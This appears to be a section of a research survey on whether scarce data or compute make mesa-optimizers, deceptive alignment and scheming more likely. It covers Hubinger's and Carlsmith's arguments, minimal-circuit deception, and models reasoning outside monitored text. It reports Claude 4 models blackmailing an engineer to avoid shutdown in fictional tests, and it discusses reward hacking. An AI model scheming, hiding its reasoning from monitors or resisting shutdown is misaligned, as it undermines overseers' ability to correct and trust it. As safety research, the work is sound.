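The mechanism is plausible because a trick that passes a pass-or-fail test earns the same reward as the intended solution, just as CoinRun's rewards were the same whether an agent had learned to get the coin or to run to the right. But a few incidents do not show how the risk changes with the amount of reinforcement learning, and Kaplan has a stake in which limits the industry adopts. Comparing equally capable models on the same tests for unintended behavior, some with more pretraining and others with more reinforcement learning, would provide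 better evidence.

Larsen and colleagues share some of these concerns. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better systems despite the limit. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods under the limit, and could catch up quickly once it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit because it would delay dangerous capabilities and developers could improve the standard over time. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

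Kaplan would instead track the loss alongside a model's capability after reinforcement learning, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

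## Arguments about mesa-optimizers and deception under each scarcity

A model needs a goal and some way of planning towards it to evade monitoring on purpose. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions under which they expected training to produce mesa-optimizers, which have both. They argued from theory because they thought mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. Several of their conditions concern the variety of the data or the amount of computation, so later experiments are relevant to them.

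### Varied tasks

To act well, a system has to rule out many ways of acting badly. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Training can rule out bad options in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can rule them out by searching once it knows what situation it is in. Tic-tac-toe, for example, needs no search because a network can play it perfectly by following simple rules.

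Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behavior. Training supplies P bits of this work, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of search. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, but the network can apply its whole x bits to whichever situation it meets. The total for each situation is

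(P − f(x))/N + x

and the argument assumes that training favors the x that makes this total largest. While the budget lasts, that is the point where f′(x) = N, so more variety means more search. The table uses the invented values P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation | Total without search | Best amount of search | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 bits | 5 bits | 1,002.5 bits |
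| 100 | 100 bits | 50 bits | 125 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |

With ten situations, search adds almost nothing. With 1,000, it does all the work.

The most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common, since real tasks usually have a lot in common. If a tenth of the tuning helped in every situation, the best amount of search for 1,000 situations would fall from 100 bits to about 5. In the in-context learning experiments, variety favored general procedures, but one of them was the induction head, which does not search.

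In this model, scarce data make search less likely only if they reduce N, the number of kinds of task. Having fewer examples of each kind leaves N unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could use the effect of N to avoid mesa-optimizers, by training many narrow systems instead of one general one.

Short training and short running time also have different effects. If shorter training cuts P to 100, search is still the best use of the budget for 1,000 situations, but the network gets only 10 bits of it. A limit on steps per input restricts x directly. If x can be at most 5, the best total for 1,000 situations falls from 100 bits to 15, and two-thirds of that comes from tuned heuristics.

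### Small networks and short programs

Search can also be a compact way to store behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that trains on only one long maze. If the maze has 3,000 junctions with two ways on from each, the route takes 3,000 bits to store. A general maze solver might take 2,000 (an invented figure). Strong pressure towards short programs could then produce search even when data is so scarce that the network sees only a single maze.

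A smaller network increases this pressure, but it may be too small to represent the search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely in larger networks, which can represent more algorithms. They also expect training to get as much performance as possible from a network of any given size, which favors compact solutions.

Search isn't the only compact solution, though. The trigonometric rule for modular addition is also much shorter than a table. There is some evidence that networks favor simplicity of a kind. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), cites experiments discussed by Mingard in which networks with random weights were more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones. A theoretical result called the Levin bound seems to predict this:

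p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant)

where p(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is close to empty, because it appears to hold for any way of choosing the weights, and finds the experiments more substantial.

Even the experiments don't support a preference for search, because they measure the simplicity of the function from inputs to outputs. A search and a lookup table that always give the same outputs are equally simple by this measure.

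### Can gradient descent find a search procedure?

A more basic objection is that gradient descent does not select for inner search at all. It changes the weights in small steps, each of which has to reduce the loss. A partly built search procedure may be useless, since generating candidates doesn't help a network that can't yet compare them. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. Search also takes up layers and weights that could hold better heuristics, which often start reducing the loss sooner.

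The Sokoban agent, which learned to plan without a built-in planner, is the best counterexample to the objection. Its mechanism may have been unusually easy to learn because each part is useful alone. Extending a path by one square helps the agent even before it can suppress a competing path. The arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 8B and Pythia support the objection, as does the difficulty Xu's models had in discovering long plans. The objection is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it gives a good reason to expect search only where a partial version already helps.

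Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that building a search program into a system would reduce the benefit of learning one. However, Leela Chess Zero has a built-in tree search, and its network seems to have learned to look ahead by training on the results of that search.

Another of their conditions applies especially to language models. People plan, so a network that predicts what people write may need to represent planning, and it could use the same machinery to make plans of its own.

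### The effect of a time limit

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because it favors doing computation during training instead of when the network runs. They also offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The speed priors are too mild to discourage search reliably, but a transformer's fixed number of layers is a strict enough limit to do so. Memory loosens this limit, because a network that can save intermediate results can continue a computation later.

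According to the same paper, a time penalty has the drawback of favoring substitute goals in any mesa-optimizers that do arise. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. A child who cares about pain can skip that reasoning. Similarly, a network with few steps per input does better with a goal that is quick to evaluate, as long as the goal reliably correlates with reward in training. Scarce running time may therefore make mesa-optimizers less common but give those that do arise worse goals.

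### A simpler goal against extra reasoning

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training only so that training will not change its goal. They call this *deceptive alignment*. Carlsmith calls a model a *schemer* if it does well in training to gain power later.

The simplicity argument for schemers is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training can produce a schemer with a very simple one. An honest model needs the goal its developers specified, which may be complicated. In one toy version of the argument, the two models have the same knowledge and planning procedure, so they differ only in the length of their goals.

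Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by being a schemer. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts, a concept such as honesty takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001 percent of the total. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so it can save parameters only in specifying which concept is its goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of 2^50 concepts, so at one parameter per bit the saving is about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model.

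But a schemer has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to hide the evidence. Carlsmith imagines a network with at most 10,000 steps for each input and supposes that deciding to play along takes ten of them. That is 0.1 percent of the computation, a thousand times the share of parameters saved under the larger estimate. Carlsmith guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity.

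This conclusion depends on giving a share of the computation about the same weight as an equal share of the parameters. The speed prior weighs computation against length very differently. In the 2016 version, running 0.1 percent longer adds a penalty of about 0.0014 bits, which a goal one bit shorter more than offsets. A schemer whose goal is 50 bits shorter would have to run 2^50 times as long to lose that advantage. Carlsmith's comparison may be closer to how a network with fixed resources works, but nobody has measured how gradient descent weighs computation against parameters.

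Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and thinks both effects could easily be too small to distinguish from noise. Training may not be sensitive to a difference of 0.1 percent, and choices such as when to stop training could matter more. It is also unclear which resources the extra reasoning would use, because it might need parameters of its own. If training did select strongly for simple goals, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, but Carlsmith doubts this prediction.

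A final argument against expecting schemers is that their heuristics may suit the task less well. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love bricks and the other for a distant payment. The one who loves bricks may develop better habits and tastes for the job. A model whose heuristics all concern the task might similarly earn more reward than one that reasons its way to the task from an unrelated goal. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight.

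### Deception in the smallest circuit

If deception takes extra time, developers might prevent it by selecting strongly for speed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed the question of whether the fastest way to solve a problem could ever involve deception. Evan Hubinger answered in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that it could. The post treats the fastest program as the *minimal circuit*, the smallest arrangement of logic gates that does the task well enough. The construction goes as follows:

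1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the minimal circuit for the whole set learns how to do each task and then does it. Each task might supply some labeled images and ask for the label of a new one.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the circuit learns is deceptive.
3. Merge the tasks into one. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there.
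4. Doing well on the merged task now means the same as doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is minimal for both. The merged task is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively.

Selecting for speed fails here because it applies to the whole circuit, not to the policies the circuit learns. The quickest way to find a policy might be to try simple ones, and a simple policy need not be fast or honest. To fix this, the outer preference for speed would have to make the inner search prefer fast policies too, which Hubinger leaves as an open problem.

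The construction also needs many tasks. According to the post, the minimal circuit for only a few tasks would probably be a lookup table. Scarce data would therefore block this particular route to deception.

In the comments, one critic noticed that the last two steps use no facts about deception or search and would work equally well for any other property of a circuit, so the argument depends on its two assumptions. Another questioned the assumption that the circuit would learn. This critic argued that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the program they want, but the fastest program could have the finished heuristics built in. Hubinger replied that for some tasks, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent.

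That reply works for tasks with endless variations, but finding the bottom of a bowl is a harmless kind of search. It doesn't make the most important assumption, that a learned policy will be deceptive, any more likely. The construction shows that a preference for speed can't guarantee honesty, but it gives no estimate of how often such a preference would fail.

### Preferring speed and simplicity together

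Real training seems to favor simple solutions to some extent, whatever developers do about speed. One reply is therefore that the preferences for simplicity and speed together count against deception. This reply is based on a comparison of three designs with the same knowledge and planning procedure.

| Design | What it stores | Extra work on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The training objective | None |
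| Slow deceiver | A simple goal of its own | Working out what training rewards, and why to comply |
| Fast deceiver | Both goals, and a test for whether training is over | Running the test |

The fast deceiver stores more than the honest model and does more work, so any mixture of the two preferences favors the honest model. The slow deceiver stores less but works longer. Suppose it saves 40 bits but takes 1,000 steps of extra reasoning on top of the 1,000 the task needs. The 2016 speed prior penalizes the extra time by only one bit, so it strongly favors the slow deceiver. With a penalty of a tenth of a bit per step, the extra reasoning adds 100 bits, which favors the honest model.

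The reply therefore holds only if extra time is penalized heavily enough, which depends on the same unknown exchange rate as before. It also covers only deception in the sense of hiding a different goal. A mesa-optimizer that hides nothing may still have learned a substitute goal, and a model that learns to fool a camera because that earns reward isn't hiding another goal. The reply also doesn't fix the failure in the minimal-circuit construction, because a network that learns new policies as it runs could select them by different standards from those that shaped the network itself.

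### When models reason before answering

Carlsmith gets 0.1 percent by assuming that a model has 10,000 steps and must decide again on every input whether to scheme. Current models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 10,000 steps per token, a 10,000-token response allows 100 million steps. If the model makes its ten-step decision once and later tokens can reuse it, the decision takes 0.00001 percent of the computation. That is a tenth of the share of parameters saved in Carlsmith's larger estimate, but still far more than the share in the 50-parameter estimate.

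Written reasoning thus removes much of the time pressure that was supposed to discourage both search and scheming. A schemer that wrote out its decision in 20 tokens would use only 0.2 percent of a 10,000-token answer, but it would leave a record that people could read. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in readable text as one way to make scheming harder.

The protection is weaker if a model can do the necessary reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings mean that developers can rely less on limits to unwritten reasoning to rule out scheming, though neither shows that these models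 scheme.

### Which combination is worst?

Putting the arguments together gives a rough prediction for each combination of data and compute. "Scarce data" here means few kinds of task.

| Data | Compute | Likely algorithm | Likely goal, if the network has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Scarce | Stored answers and quick heuristics | Many goals fit, but the network has little means of pursuing them |
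| Scarce | Ample | Stored answers, or search if something in training strongly favors compact solutions | Many goals fit, including ones that take long to evaluate |
| Ample | Scarce | Heuristics if steps are few; compact procedures if the network is small | Substitutes that are quick to evaluate |
| Ample | Ample | General procedures, with search where it pays | The intended goal only if the data distinguish it from others |

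When data is scarce and compute is ample, networks often memorize their training data, as they did in the ungrokking experiments and as in-context learners did with a moderate number of tasks. A network that has only memorized is unreliable in new situations, but it isn't capable enough there to pursue the wrong goal skillfully. This is a reason to doubt that the combination is the worst case, even though few examples are consistent with many goals and ample compute allows slow, elaborate programs.

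The effect of extra compute depends on how the developer uses it. Longer training favored memorizing in those experiments, but extra computation per move helped the Sokoban agents generalize from few levels. If the agents generalized by planning, which nobody has checked, then extra computation per input is more likely than longer training to produce search when data is scarce.

A more dangerous combination is plentiful data about skills and scarce data about goals. The CoinRun agents, for example, trained on 100,000 varied levels in which the coin never moved. Suppose 1,024 goals are equally plausible. Ten cases that each rule out half of the remaining goals would identify the right one, but a million cases in which all the goals lead to the same action would rule out none. More compute makes this worse by improving the skills without narrowing down the goal.

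Sometimes the data shows what is being rewarded, but training can't use that evidence. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, with reward only for the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a network that values pressing the button behaves the same as one that values light, so training doesn't favor either. A successful schemer is an extreme case, since it behaves well on whatever data the developer adds. Data about goals can help most before a model has both a goal of its own and an understanding of training.

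### Alignment training as a stage short of data

Language models learn skills from trillions of tokens and thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. The stage that teaches them how to behave is far smaller and can't cover every situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces one failure to such a gap. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their training in good behavior was ordinary chat, but in the tests they acted on their own using software tools.

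The researchers think that where this training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Two results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

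Kutasov and colleagues tested what kind of data fills the gap by training Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measuring how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behavior and better explanations | About 30 million | About 3% |
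| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action helped surprisingly little, while responses that discussed the ethical reasons helped much more. In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, yet this data worked as well as the largest set while using about 1/28 as much text.

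The advantage was greater outside these tests. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score in a similar audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included the test-like dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Training on cases close to a test can therefore hide misbehavior that remains in other situations.

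The results fit the idea that a model learns a general rule from reasons but only a list of cases from examples, though the datasets also differed in quality. The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each response to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, although the unrevised responses were also meant to follow the constitution. Since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote data for its own further training, subliminal learning from the instructions used to produce the responses might also have contributed. The researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

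Variety also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to reinforcement learning tasks based on harmful requests. The model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were useless for the tasks and the requests stayed the same. In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

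Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different specifications of good behavior, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still learn different values, because the alignment examples fitted both sets of values and the earlier documents determined which set a model learned. When alignment data are scarce, the documents a model was trained on beforehand may matter as much as the alignment examples.

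Another response is to collect examples of the decisions that matter most. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including choices such as whether to evade human control and what to do with a chance to run the world. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. The training would also need to be consistent with what capability training teaches the model, where flawed tasks may reward the opposite behavior.

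These methods have not solved the problem of generalization. In December 2026, seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with their study, which found some data that generalized much better than the obvious choice, but used a limited set of tests on models that are now old. Kutasov and colleagues also warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

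In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Better behavior on unfamiliar tests is good evidence that a model has learned more than a list of cases, but weaker evidence that it isn't scheming, because a capable schemer would try to pass those tests too. Lindsey's team is working on ways to detect misaligned reasoning in a model's internal activity when the model doesn't write it down.
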